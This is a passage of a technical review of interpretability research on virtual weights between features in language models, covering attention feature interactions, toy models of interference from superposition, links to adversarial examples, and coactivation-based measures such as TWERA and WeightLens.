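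An earlier step works as it does in small models. Heads attend from "Sally" to "Aunt" because "first name" features on the query side interact with "title preceding name" features on the key side. In a version with "Aunt Mary Sue", two matches contribute to the attention score, with little interaction between them. "Mary" features match "token after 'Mary'" features, and the features for names of aunts and uncles match each other.

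Attention can redirect a connection depending on the context. When a model is asked whether a banana is yellow, it answers yes, and features on the "banana" token feed a "plausible properties of things" feature. When it is asked whether a banana is red, it answers no, and broadly similar features on the same token feed a "discordant statements" feature. Kamath and colleagues could not explain this difference from the source features, but they found that different attention heads carried the two connections. Pairing banana with yellow raises the scores of one set of heads and lowers those of the other, and pairing banana with red does the opposite. When they strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads, the answer changed from yes to no.

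The difference between these heads is also visible in their parameters alone. The interactions between features through the QK matrix are mostly positive for heads that detect agreement and mostly negative for heads that detect a mismatch. This is good evidence that QK weights can describe something general about a head, although they don't give the attention weight on a particular text.

The method has a drawback for anyone who wants global weights. Without transcoders, the effect of one feature on another through an MLP layer is no longer linear, and Kamath and colleagues warn that their attributions may be highly specific to the prompt. The attributions also explain attention scores rather than the final attention weights. The results include the scores at competing positions, but a person still has to work out which of those positions matter.

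Others have looked for more compact descriptions. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, search for small subspaces in which queries and keys align when a head gives a high score. They found such subspaces in large language models for categories of meaning and for binding, the tracking of which items in a text belong together. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) expresses a head's computation as a weighted sum over pairs of features at different positions. It then turns the terms of that sum into readable rules, each of which makes an output feature more or less likely.

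Researchers can also replace the attention layers themselves. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has added interpretable attention units to MLP transcoders, and users can generate the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. But Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out in *HeadVis* that several existing methods of this kind simplify what each unit writes while leaving the computation of where it attends about as complicated as before.

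### Beyond single prompts

Luger and colleagues built a tool for examining attention heads across the full range of text, and found that explanations based on single examples are often incomplete. One early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, already known for measuring line width, also links the pieces of a long word or a year. For example, the tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first. The feature pairs on individual examples suggested that this works for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when they tested the years one by one, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

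Another head attends to the odd one out. It was tested on 185 sentences, each of which listed five cities as belonging to one country although one of them was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. This happens because a country's query points away from the keys of its own cities (average cosine similarity −0.47) and is nearly orthogonal to the keys of cities elsewhere (+0.01). Countries and their own cities are positively aligned in the residual stream, so the head's matrices reverse the relationship.

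On ordinary text the same head was much harder to follow. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently irrelevant "a". An earlier head had copied Zambia features from the name of a Zambian charity to that "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they substituted 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27, so the rule held roughly, but its strength varied a lot. They studied one pair of positions at a time and say they would miss any logic that depends on competition among keys.

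A third head helps with multiple-choice questions. Its query-side feature for being about to answer such a question interacts with a "correct answer" feature on the key side. When Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix, it landed close to features for other kinds of relevant content, although these were almost orthogonal to it in the residual stream. The multiple-choice query feature should therefore have sizeable QK weights with many of these features, including some that are never active in the same text as it, a problem that also affects direct virtual weights. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head does one general job, finding the content the model is about to repeat, which would make the unused weights a by-product of a real pattern. They are not fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and have no description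 of the job precise enough to test.

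## Evidence from toy models on why large weights can join unrelated features

In a language model, large weights between features that never occur together are hard to explain because nobody knows which connections are useful. Researchers have therefore studied very small networks, where they choose both the features and the correct connections.

Their main explanation is weight superposition. Because features in superposition have overlapping directions, the dot product that gives their virtual weight is nonzero whether or not the computation needs a connection. Chris Olah set out the idea in a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). Suppose a task calls for certain "ideal weights" between features. A network that compresses the features into a few dimensions has to store all these ideal weights in one small matrix, where they leak into each other. On his account,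 an ideal weight from A to B adds the following to the apparent weight from C to D:

leak = ideal weight × (A · C) × (B · D)

If the ideal weight between features A and B is 1, A · C is 0.31 and B · D is −0.81, then C and D get a weight of about −0.25, even if the task never connects them.

### Five features in two dimensions

The smallest clear example comes from the 2022 toy models of Elhage and colleagues. The network takes a list of feature values x, compresses it with a matrix W, expands it again with the same matrix transposed, adds a constant b (the bias) to each result and sets negative results to zero:

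output = max(0, WᵀWx + b)

The toy model's task is to output the values it was given. Each column of W is one feature's direction, and WᵀW is the matrix of virtual weights between the features.

When a toy model represents five equally important, rarely active features in two dimensions, their directions form a regular pentagon. If each vector has length 1, the weight between two features is the cosine of the angle between them, so each feature has a weight of 1 to itself, +0.31 to its two neighbours and −0.81 to the other two. The task needs only each feature's weight to itself, but a plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so some of the other weights can't be zero.

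When only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the five outputs before the bias are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The cut-off at zero removes the negative values, so negative interference does not affect the final output here. A bias of −0.31 also removes the two false activations, but reduces feature 1's output to 0.69. Elhage and colleagues found that trained models use a slight negative bias and lengthen the vectors to compensate.

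Here are the outputs with that bias and vectors of length 1, when every active feature has a value of 1:

| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Features 2 and 5 are both neighbours of feature 1, but not of each other. When both are active, each adds 0.31 to feature 1, and the total of 0.62 is more than the bias subtracts. Each also subtracts 0.81 from the other, leaving 0.19, which the bias removes. The network therefore outputs a positive value for feature 1, which is absent, and zero for features 2 and 5, which are present.

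This failure adds little to the average loss if it rarely happens. Elhage and colleagues write the average loss as a sum of the losses with no features active, one active, two active and so on, each weighted by its probability. As features get rarer, the cases with at most one active feature dominate. If each of the five features is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, exactly one is active on about 20% of inputs and two or more on about 2%.

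The alternative is to store two features perfectly and output the best constant guess for the other three. In the simple case where active features always have a value of 1, if each feature is active 5% of the time, the pentagon's total squared error averages about 0.04, compared with 0.14 for storing two features. If each feature is active half the time, the pentagon's error rises to about 1.5, compared with 0.75 for storing two. So the pentagon, with its unnecessary weights, is the better solution only when features are rare.

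### Copying 100 features through 20 dimensions

Olah and colleagues returned to this network in 2025, in an informal note that they call "very preliminary". They mostly reinterpreted the network, treating it as a circuit that copies each feature through a narrow bottleneck. With 100 features, the correct circuit has a weight of 1 from each feature to itself, and the other 9,900 weights are zero.

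The first toy model has 100 features but only 20 dimensions, and each feature is active on 2% of inputs. A network this narrow can't come close to the correct circuit, however long it trains. If every feature keeps a weight of 1 to itself, the root-mean-square size of the other 9,900 weights must be at least 0.2.

Olah and colleagues stopped training early because the results then looked more like those in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's earlier study of a one-layer language model. The distribution of weights resembled that of a Hebrew feature's connections to output tokens. When they trained to convergence with features active 25% of the time, the pentagon's angles also appeared in this kind of model's weights. With features active only 0.1% of the time, there was no clean geometry, but the interference weights never exceeded a certain size.

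They also trained a second copy from a different random seed, which changed the starting weights and the sample of training data. They plotted each weight in one copy against the same weight in the other. The real weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. In fully trained copies, the real weights agreed perfectly. The interference weights became more structured but still did not agree. Josh Batson had earlier seen a similar pattern when he compared the output weights of two language models.

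The comparison suggests that one could identify interference by training a model several times and looking for connections that don't recur, since connections the task needs should appear in every run. But Elhage and colleagues found that correlations in the data strongly influence which features share dimensions, so two runs can end up with the same interference, which this test would miss. In a language model, one would also have to match features between runs before comparing weights, and some features may have no match.

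### When real and interference weights are the same size

If interference weights were always smaller than real ones, one could simply ignore small weights. In the one-layer language model, however, the two kinds overlapped in size for a feature that responds to base64, a way of encoding data as ordinary characters. Olah and colleagues built a second toy model to reproduce this. Its target is:

target output = max(0, Ax − 0.1)

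Here A is a table of ideal weights between 128 input features and 128 output features, with eight blocks along the diagonal that each link 16 inputs to 16 outputs. About a tenth of the entries within the blocks are nonzero, with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. That makes roughly 205 real connections out of 16,384 possible ones, and none joins features in different blocks. The network has to approximate this circuit through 16 dimensions, with each input active 30% of the time. Because A is not symmetric, the network uses separate matrices to compress and to expand.

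In the trained network, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cut-off separated them. This is partly because some ideal weights are close to zero. The real weights also tend to be smaller than their ideal values.

Finding a setting like this took some searching. In other settings, two copies of the network settled into either the same arrangement or arrangements too different to compare usefully. Even with the block structure, the desired combination of overlap and variation between seeds did not last when training ran to convergence. The model shows that interference can hide real weights, but not that it generally does so in fully trained networks.

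Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) partially replicated the second model's results in *Matryoshka Attribution*, which is somewhat reassuring. They rebuilt the model from its description, but kept the compressing matrix fixed instead of training it, and got the same patterns across different learning rates and starting weights. Their version therefore shows what happens when a network has to work around an arbitrary compression, which is not quite the same as learning one.

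An appendix to the 2025 note more directly tests features that never occur together. Olah and colleagues took two sets of 100 features and, on each input, activated two features from only one of the sets. The weights between the sets varied more than those within a set and included very large negative values. As the pentagon shows, training would allow this because a negative weight does harm only when it suppresses a feature that should be active, and features from different sets are never active together. Elhage and colleagues had likewise found that toy models tend to give mutually exclusive features opposite directions. A large negative weight between two features may therefore mean only that training did not penalize interference between them.

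### Two definitions of interference

So far a weight has counted as interference if the target circuit doesn't contain it. Olah and colleagues turn this into a definition by splitting each observed weight into two parts:

observed weight = ideal weight + interference

Their other definition is based on how the loss changes when they set only that weight to zero. A weight is real if removing it raises the loss, and interference if removing it lowers the loss or makes no difference. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* later applies this definition to a trained transformer.

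The two definitions can disagree. Suppose a connection's ideal weight is 0.8 but its weight in the trained network is 0.6. The connection contains interference of −0.2 under the ideal-weight definition, but it is a real weight under the loss definition because the network does worse without it.

In the pentagon, the weight from feature 2 to feature 1 is +0.31, but its ideal value is zero, so it is all interference under the ideal-weight definition. When features 2 and 5 are active, removing the weight corrects the false activation of feature 1. When features 1 and 2 are active, removing it lowers feature 1's output from 1 to 0.69, because the weight was cancelling out the bias. Both changes are the same size, so whether the weight is real under the loss definition depends on the data as well as the network. If the two pairs are equally common, the effects on average loss cancel out, leaving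 aside the rarer inputs with three or more active features. If features 1 and 2 usually occur together, removing the weight raises the average loss, so the weight is real under the loss definition.

The ideal-weight definition has a different problem, which is that nobody knows a language model's ideal weights. One could try to find them by giving every virtual weight its own parameter and training further, hoping to remove the interference. Olah and colleagues explain why this might not remove it cleanly. Features usually respond to a mixture of things, so the loss may slightly favour some interference weights. With the extra capacity, training could also create new superposition, or new connections that the compressed network did not represent. They suggest instead learning which of the existing virtual weights to keep, with a small penalty for each one kept.

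Both definitions also require far too much computation for a large model, because the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features. The ideal-weight definition requires storing and training a weight for every pair of features, and the loss definition requires a separate test for every pair. Olah and colleagues worry that models will ultimately need billions of features.

### Looking for real weights cheaply

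Olah and colleagues therefore tried four cheaper measures on the second toy model:

- the size of the weight
- expected attribution, the weight's average effect on its target over the data
- target-weighted attribution, which gives more credit for large effects on strongly active targets
- frequency, or how often the source and target are active together

They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. They then ranked the weights by each measure and examined the trade-off between precision (the share of selected weights that are real) and recall (the share of real weights selected). They decided recall was the wrong target because some real weights matter much more than others. When they replaced it with "loss gain", the sum of the selected weights' individual effects on the loss, the measures looked much more promising.

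Adding up the effects of individual weights can mislead. In the pentagon, features 2 and 5 together cause a false activation of feature 1. Removing the weight from either one to feature 1 corrects the error completely, so each weight gets full credit for the same improvement, and the sum counts it twice. Arora and colleagues object more generally that testing one weight at a time ignores how weights interact. They instead removed all but the top-ranked weights at once and measured the resulting loss.

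The paper's own method learns a score for every weight. At each training step it picks a random number k, partly removes the weights outside the top k, and adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. This produces a single ranking meant to work for any k. This method and Expected Gradients, which averages the gradient of the loss at random points between the intact and altered networks, did far better than the four measures that need less compute, and came close to a perfect ranking of weights by their effect on the loss. With the best version of the learned scores, keeping only the top-ranked weights gave a lower loss than keeping all of them. So at least in this toy model, some of the interference is harmful and can be removed.

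However, Arora and colleagues had to learn a score for every pair of features, which is easy with 16,384 pairs and much harder with trillions. Their result still shows that the measures requiring little compute miss information about a weight's importance that is available from the loss.

Recovering the ideal weights directly would avoid the need to rank the weights, but the usual methods of compressed sensing can't be relied on to do this. Compressed sensing is a branch of mathematics that can often recover a long list of numbers from a much shorter one, if most numbers in the long list are zero. Its usual methods require each number in the short list to be a weighted sum of those in the long list. Olah assumed in a 2023 note that weights combine in this way, but the 2025 note gives a simple counterexample.

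Suppose a network has to double two features using only one dimension. It gives them opposite directions, so the compressed value is x₁ − x₂. Multiplying this value by 2 doubles whichever feature is active, and the cut-off at zero sends the result to the right output. A single weight of 2 therefore serves both features, whereas adding the weights each feature needs would give 4. Olah and colleagues suggest that shared weights may sometimes behave more like a maximum than a sum, apart from complications with signs. In that case, standard compressed sensing may not recover the ideal weights.

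### What carries over to language models

The toy models show that large unnecessary weights can arise even when researchers know every feature exactly, so finding better features won't necessarily get rid of them. Toy models can't be used to determine how many of a language model's virtual weights are interference, because that depends on how many features the model has, how often they occur and which ones occur together. The researchers chose all of these in their experiments. They chose some settings to imitate an earlier language model, so the toy models' resemblance to it is weak evidence that the large weights in both have the same cause.

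Assuming that features are independent is particularly unrealistic. In text, features for French and Paris would presumably occur together more often than chance. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that interference between correlated features can be constructive. Each feature then helps reconstruct the other in proportion to what they share, and related features form clusters. Researchers who treated every weight outside the ideal circuit as noise would discard these contributions. Olah had already suggested in 2023 that weights could interfere constructively, although he thought interference between features was always harmful.

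The correlated toy models of Elhage and colleagues behave differently when they have enough dimensions. They gave a network ten dimensions and two sets of ten features, with the features in each set active at the same time. The network made the features within each set nearly perpendicular, so almost all the overlap was between sets. If language models do the same, features active on the same prompt may interfere with each other very little, even if there is a great deal of interference across the model as a whole. Interference would then be a much bigger problem for global weights than for attribution graphs, but this is a conjecture based on very small networks.

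The toy networks are also much simpler than a transformer. They have a single narrow bottleneck and no attention, and the output comes directly after the interference. In a language model, later layers could correct an interference weight's effect or make it worse.

### Whether researchers can ignore interference

Olah and colleagues lean towards ignoring interference weights when studying alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend). They argue that these weights are essentially noise, because they do not help the model and a larger model without superposition could work without them. On this view, the real weights contain the computation that training selected for, so they are the ones to study to find out what a model has learned to do.

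Interference weights still affect what the network computes, and they may help explain adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause a network to make a mistake. Suppose 100 unrelated features each have an interference weight of 0.1 to some target. An attacker who raises each feature by 0.03 adds only 0.003 to the target through each one, but 0.3 in total, which could be enough to overcome a bias that normally filters out the noise.

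In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. They hesitated to say how far this explains adversarial examples in practice, because other plausible theories don't involve superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link in both directions, again with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Making features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it, except for a dip when features formed opposite pairs. Training networks on attacked inputs reduced superposition. In one comparison, the average interference between features was about twice as large in an ordinary network as in a robust one.

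In ResNet18, an image classifier, the experiments could test only whether making the network resistant to attacks changes its superposition, not the reverse, because nobody has a way to control superposition in a real network. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of attack-resistant versions more accurately, which suggests that these versions have less superposition. However, reconstruction error is an indirect measure of superposition, and something else about the attack-resistant versions might lower it.

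Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the form of adversarial attacks. They trained small networks with fewer dimensions than classes to decide which class had the most evidence in the input. In theory, the best attack changes each piece of evidence in proportion to how much its direction overlaps with the difference between the right and wrong class directions, so it also changes evidence for unrelated classes. Attacks found by a standard search procedure matched this prediction, with cosine similarities from 0.92 to 0.97, compared with about zero for random changes. Attacks on image classifiers with an added bottleneck also had the predicted structure. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for this vulnerability.

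None of these experiments involved virtual weights in a language model, but they show that a weight can be useless on ordinary data and still matter when someone chooses the input. The loss definition averages over ordinary data, so it would count such a weight as interference. A description that leaves it out might be accurate about what the network learned and still fail to predict how it behaves under attack. Olah and colleagues say that their case for ignoring interference "warrants serious scrutiny" and that they are not fully convinced by it, but they think it is probably right, at least in the weaker form that interference weights matter much less for alignment than real ones. They also suggest that global analysis of a model may be possible only if their case is right.

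## Evidence from text on which connections are ever used

Unlike in toy models, researchers have no list of correct connections to check a trained language model's weights against. But they can run the model on a large amount of text and record which features are active on the same token. If a source feature and a target feature are never active together in that text, even a large weight between them never added to the target's activation there.

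Ameisen and colleagues began with one feature in the cross-layer transcoder for their 18-layer research model. They called it "say a game name" because it promotes the names of games as the next token. Many of the features connected to it by the largest virtual weights, positive and negative, were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. A few made sense, including another "say a game name" feature and one for Ultimate frisbee.

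Ameisen and colleagues think the useful connections are in the list but hidden among unused ones because of interference, not because the transcoder learned poor features or virtual weights contain little information. The toy models give reason to expect such interference when millions of features share a residual stream.

### Large weights between features that never coactivate

A single feature might be unusual, so they repeated the analysis on a larger sample. They sampled 1,000 features, spread equally across the layers, from those that were active on addition prompts and had survived pruning in the attribution graphs. They then calculated the virtual weights for all the inputs and outputs of these features, and checked which pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens of the transcoder's training data.

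Most of the weights were small, and most of the smallest were unused. In many of the plotted size ranges, fewer than 10% of the pairs ever coactivated. But a significant proportion of the largest positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile (one weight in a million), were also unused.

The unused small weights are unsurprising, given how rarely features are active. In the largest transcoder for this model, about 88 of the 10 million features are active on an average token, so an average feature is active on roughly one token in 114,000. If two such features were independent, they would coactivate on about one token in 13 billion, and a sample of 150 million tokens would probably contain no example. Features from addition prompts may well be more common than average, but two unrelated features would still normally never coactivate.

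The large positive weights are more surprising, because they push the target towards its threshold whenever the source is active, which should make coactivation more likely. If the source was active in the sample but the target was never active at the same time, either the push was too weak to reach the threshold or other inputs cancelled it.

Ameisen and colleagues describe this result as suggestive of interference, not as proof, because the sample may have missed the tokens on which a connection is used. For example, a pair that coactivates once in 50 million tokens has about a 5% chance of being absent from a sample of 150 million, if its appearances are independent. The largest transcoder for this model was trained on about 3 billion tokens, in which the same pair would appear around 60 times. With so many pairs, some connections that look unused are probably just rarely used.

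Their other caveat concerns large negative weights, which were common among all pairs but much less common among pairs that coactivated. This would happen even without interference, since a source with a strong negative weight may keep its target inactive whenever the source is active. A lack of coactivation could then mean that the connection is working. The positive weights are therefore the better evidence of interference, although they come from one fairly small model and from features chosen for their role in addition.

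### Weighting a connection by how often it is used

If the trouble with virtual weights is that they ignore the text, an obvious remedy is to bring the text back in. Ameisen and colleagues do this with a measure called expected residual attribution (ERA). On any one token, leaving normalisation aside, source i adds its activation times the virtual weight, aᵢ × Vᵢⱼ, to the input of target j. ERA counts this contribution only if the target is active, and averages it over all tokens:

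ERA = E[1(aⱼ > 0) × aᵢ × Vᵢⱼ] = Vᵢⱼ × E[1(aⱼ > 0) × aᵢ]

E is the average over tokens, and 1(aⱼ > 0) is 1 if the target is active and 0 otherwise. Vᵢⱼ comes out of the average because it is the same on every token. The result is similar to averaging the edge between the two features over many attribution graphs, except that it leaves out whatever attention heads carry.

ERA treats a token on which the target is barely active the same as one on which it is strongly active. This is a drawback because a feature's weak activations are often polysemantic. Ameisen and colleagues therefore replace the 1 or 0 with the target's activation, and divide by the average of that activation. They call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

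TWERA = Vᵢⱼ × E[aᵢ × aⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

The fraction is the source's average activation, with each token weighted by the target's activation. TWERA is therefore the source's typical contribution to the target's input when the target is active. Unlike ERA, it doesn't shrink just because the target is rarely active.

Suppose a target is active on 2.5% of tokens, always with an activation of 4, and has three possible sources:

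| Source | Virtual weight | When the source is active | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | Never on the same token as the target | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0.3 | At 5 on 2% of tokens, always with the target | 0.03 | 1.2 |
| Z | 0.01 | At 100 on every token | 0.025 | 1.0 |

For Y, the average of the product of the two activations is 0.02 × 5 × 4 = 0.4, and the target's average activation is 0.025 × 4 = 0.1. The ratio is 4, and multiplying it by the virtual weight of 0.3 gives 1.2. This is Y's average contribution over the tokens where the target is active: 1.5 on four-fifths of them and 0 on the rest.

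X ranks first by virtual weight, even though it has never helped to activate the target, but it ranks last by TWERA, which is the improvement Ameisen and colleagues wanted. However, Z's TWERA is almost as high as Y's, although its virtual weight is 30 times smaller. Z adds 1.0 to the target's input on every token, including the 97.5% on which the target is inactive, so it can't explain why the target is active on some tokens and not on others. Subtracting each source's average contribution over all tokens would give Y a score of 1.17 and Z a score of 0.

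### What the weighting did for the game feature

When Ameisen and colleagues reordered the connections of the "say a game name" feature by TWERA, many more of the top connections were interpretable. The other "say a game name" feature and the Ultimate frisbee feature stayed on the list, while many unrelated features dropped out. The researchers take this as a sign that the virtual weights already contained useful information.

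The reordered list is weaker evidence than it looks. Features active on the same tokens tend to concern the same subjects, so a list that favours coactive features would look sensible even if the virtual weights were random. A fairer test would compare TWERA with a ranking by coactivation alone. The two features that already stood out in the original list are better evidence for the virtual weights, because that list did not use coactivation statistics.

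Ameisen and colleagues also noticed that many connections with high TWERA had extremely small virtual weights. They concluded that TWERA relies heavily on coactivation and changes which connections count as important, rather than only filtering out large interference weights.

Some of these promotions may be justified, because the units of virtual weights are partly arbitrary. Rescaling Z could raise its virtual weight from 0.01 to 1 without changing what it contributes. The training penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use depends on a feature's activation multiplied by the length of its decoder vectors, so it doesn't favor either the original or the rescaled Z. TWERA is also the same for both. Its weakness in this example is that it gives Z a higher value for being active all the time.

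TWERA also measures only a source's contribution to the target's input, which can be large even when the target hardly affects what the model predicts. This is one reason Turner, Wu and Batson later replaced TWERA with effectiveness, a measure of each weight's effect on the output.

### A property of the model, or of the model and the text?

According to *Circuit Insights*, TWERA is limited as a purely weight-based method because it depends on the dataset that supplies the coactivation statistics. Suppose that in a different dataset, Y is active on only 10% of the tokens where the target is active. Y's TWERA falls from 1.2 to 0.15 while Z's stays at 1.0, so their ranking reverses although the model's parameters have not changed.

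TWERA therefore depends on both the model and the text used to measure it. It can still serve as a global description, because any statement about how a model usually works has to refer to some range of inputs, and the model's training text is a reasonable choice. But this dependence limits what researchers can infer about unfamiliar inputs. If a new kind of text made X and the target active together, X would contribute 0.9 for each unit of its activation, and a researcher who had discarded X because its TWERA was zero would not expect this. The virtual weight stays the same on the new text, but researchers have to measure the coactivation statistics again.

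Virtual weights also depend on the text used to train the transcoder, but they are fixed after training, whereas TWERA still varies with the text used to compute it.

### Why coactivation misses inhibition

A source can matter to a target by keeping it inactive. Suppose a target's other inputs add up to 4 on 2.5% of tokens, its threshold is zero, and an inhibiting source is active at 3 on half of those tokens. With a virtual weight of −1, the source reduces the target's activation from 4 to 1, and its TWERA is −0.6. With a virtual weight of −2, the source reduces the target's input to −2, so the target is inactive. The two features then never coactivate, so the stronger inhibitor's ERA and TWERA are both zero, the same as for X, which does nothing.

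Ameisen and colleagues had found an important connection of this kind while studying hallucinations in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In that model, features for familiar people and things suppress "can't answer" features. Explaining why the model makes up an answer requires explaining why the "can't answer" features were inactive. A filter based on coactivation would tend to remove the connections that explain this inactivity.

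They found this circuit by comparing pairs of prompts, one about a well-known person such as Michael Jordan and one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin". A feature active on only one prompt of a pair was a candidate for suppression. The method works well if a researcher already suspects what the model is suppressing, but it is hard to apply to millions of features at once.

Keeping every large negative weight would not solve the problem. In the toy models, features from sets that never occurred together also had very large negative weights, and those weights served no function. An unused negative weight could be either an effective inhibitor or interference between unrelated features, and coactivations cannot distinguish the two because none are recorded in either case.

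To tell them apart, we need to know whether the target would have been active without the source. For single prompts, Ameisen and colleagues suggest removing active features and looking for inactive ones that are only "one ablation away" from being active. Doing this over a large body of text would give a measure of inhibition. In the invented example, removing the source with a weight of −2 restores the target's input to 4, whereas removing an unrelated source would leave the target inactive. This would take a lot of computation, because a very large number of inactive features would have to be checked on every token.

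### Restricting the analysis to a narrow domain

Ameisen and colleagues had more success when they left the virtual weights unchanged and considered fewer features. They gave the models 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and kept only the features active on at least 10 prompts. In the 18-layer model, this left 2,931 features, which form about 4 million pairs, compared with tens of trillions in the full transcoder.

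Addition also makes it much easier to tell what each feature does. The researchers could plot each feature's activation on every possible addition problem in a 100 by 100 grid. A feature for a particular total appears as a diagonal line, and one that depends on the last digits of the two numbers appears as regularly spaced points. The plot completely describes the feature within this domain, so nobody has to guess what it does from a sample of text.

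When the researchers had only examples from ordinary text, they mistook a "6 + 9" feature for one representing sums that end in 5, because of the text that followed it in those examples. That mistake would have made its connection to the real "ends in 5" features look like one sum feature feeding another, and the step that combines the two digits would have seemed to be missing.

Most of the connections between the remaining features made sense given what the source and target do. Some features detect one of the two numbers, or a property of it such as its last digit. They feed "lookup table" features such as "6 + 9", which respond to particular combinations. The lookup table features feed features for properties of the sum, some precise and some approximate, and these push the model towards the matching answers. Many features also promote answers directly. The "6 + 9" feature, for instance,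 promotes answers that end in 5. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

The graph for 36+59 suggested this arrangement for one sum, and the virtual weights show that the same kinds of feature connect in the same way across the domain. Earlier research on neurons described a "bag of heuristics" for arithmetic, which Ameisen and colleagues say the connections turn into a "Graph of Heuristics". The 18-layer model has similar families of features to Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they are less precise. The 18-layer model gets 98.6% of the sums right, while Haiku gets 100%.

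Restricting the domain handles inhibition better than TWERA does. Two features can both pass the test without ever being active on the same prompt, so a strong negative weight between them stays in the graph. A target that another feature suppresses on some sums is still included if it is active on at least 10 others, and only features that are inactive on nearly all the sums drop out.

The disadvantage of restricting the domain is that the conclusions apply only within it. In ordinary text, the same features may have other important inputs that the restriction has removed. Researchers also need to know in advance which behaviour to study in order to choose a domain. Few behaviours can be tested on every possible case, as two-digit addition can.

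Ameisen and colleagues studied refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found features for many specific kinds of harm among the global inputs to the "harmful request" features. We would expect this if the model forms a general concept of a harmful request from particular examples. A graph for a single request would be unlikely to show so many of these features. But the feature labels are less reliable here than for addition. The researchers suspect that a name like "harmful request" groups together features that have different, more specialised roles at different depths of the model.

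Dunefsky and colleagues had earlier used a narrow domain to choose only the target features. GPT-2 Small tends to complete "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a number above 37, and they tested it on 100 such prompts, one for each two-digit year. They picked the features in a late layer whose activations varied most across these prompts. They then looked for the first-layer features with the largest fixed coefficients to these targets through one attention head, whether or not those first-layer features were active on the prompts.

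The tokens that most strongly activated these first-layer features included two-digit numbers. Dunefsky and colleagues found this somewhat unexpected, since only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers. In this case, large fixed coefficients pointed to sensible sources without any filtering of the sources. It may have helped that their transcoders had only about 25,000 features per layer, so fewer unrelated features could rank near the top.

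### Using weights to predict when a feature is active

If virtual weights describe a model's general behaviour, we should be able to predict from them when a feature will be active. Dunefsky and colleagues tried this in nine "blind case studies" of features in GPT-2 Small, where they had to work out what a feature responds to without seeing any of the text that activates it. They could use the fixed weights and, to varying degrees, activations on prompts whose words were hidden from them.

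In one case, the researchers traced a feature's inputs to semicolons, surnames, years and opening brackets, and guessed correctly that it responds to semicolons in academic citations. By their own count, five of the nine attempts succeeded, two mostly succeeded and two failed. This is encouraging, but one success was the prediction that a feature would be largely uninterpretable and sometimes respond to Cyrillic text. Because they also used activations, the results don't show how accurate guesses from the weights alone would have been.

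In one of the partial successes, the strongest fixed connections to a feature came from features for "caught", "captured" and "catch", so the researchers predicted that it would respond to past-tense synonyms of "to catch". The examples that activated it most strongly all contained forms of "caught" and none of the synonyms. The researchers could correctly infer the response to "caught" from the weights, but not that the other words would lack the same effect.

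WeightLens, a method introduced in *Circuit Insights* in 2025, automates this kind of prediction. It assumes that a fixed connection is meaningful only if it is much larger than the others. For each transcoder feature, it calculates the connection to every token embedding and selects as candidates the tokens whose connections are at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the average, depending on the model. It does the same for connections to features in earlier layers, with a cut-off of 3, and adds the tokens that describe those features to the candidates. It then checks each candidate by running the model on that token alone, and keeps only the tokens that activate the feature.

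The check is necessary because a connection's size alone is a poor guide to whether it is ever used. One feature in Google's Gemma-2-2B responds to forms of the word "all", but its largest connections to token embeddings are to "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. Another feature responds to insects that live on plants, especially larvae, and one of its strongest connections is to a feature for questions and FAQ pages. A cut-off of 3 standard deviations is also fairly lenient with so many features. If the weights followed a normal distribution, about 20 of the roughly 16,000 features in each earlier layer would pass it on the positive side by chance.

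Some large weights correspond to connections that are used on text. The "all" feature has a very strong connection from an earlier feature for the same word, and this connection also appears in the attribution graph for "The team completed all". The earlier feature reads the embedding of "all" directly. The virtual weights were therefore right about the route to the "all" feature, although that feature's direct connections to the embeddings were misleading.

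WeightLens produced descriptions that passed the check for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In a comparison on about 250 features per layer of Gemma-2-2B, its descriptions scored roughly as well as or better than those based on activating examples, both on clarity and on whether the features responded to the texts described. They did worse on purity, which measures whether a feature is active only on the kind of text described, probably because many features also respond to contexts that a list of single tokens can't express.

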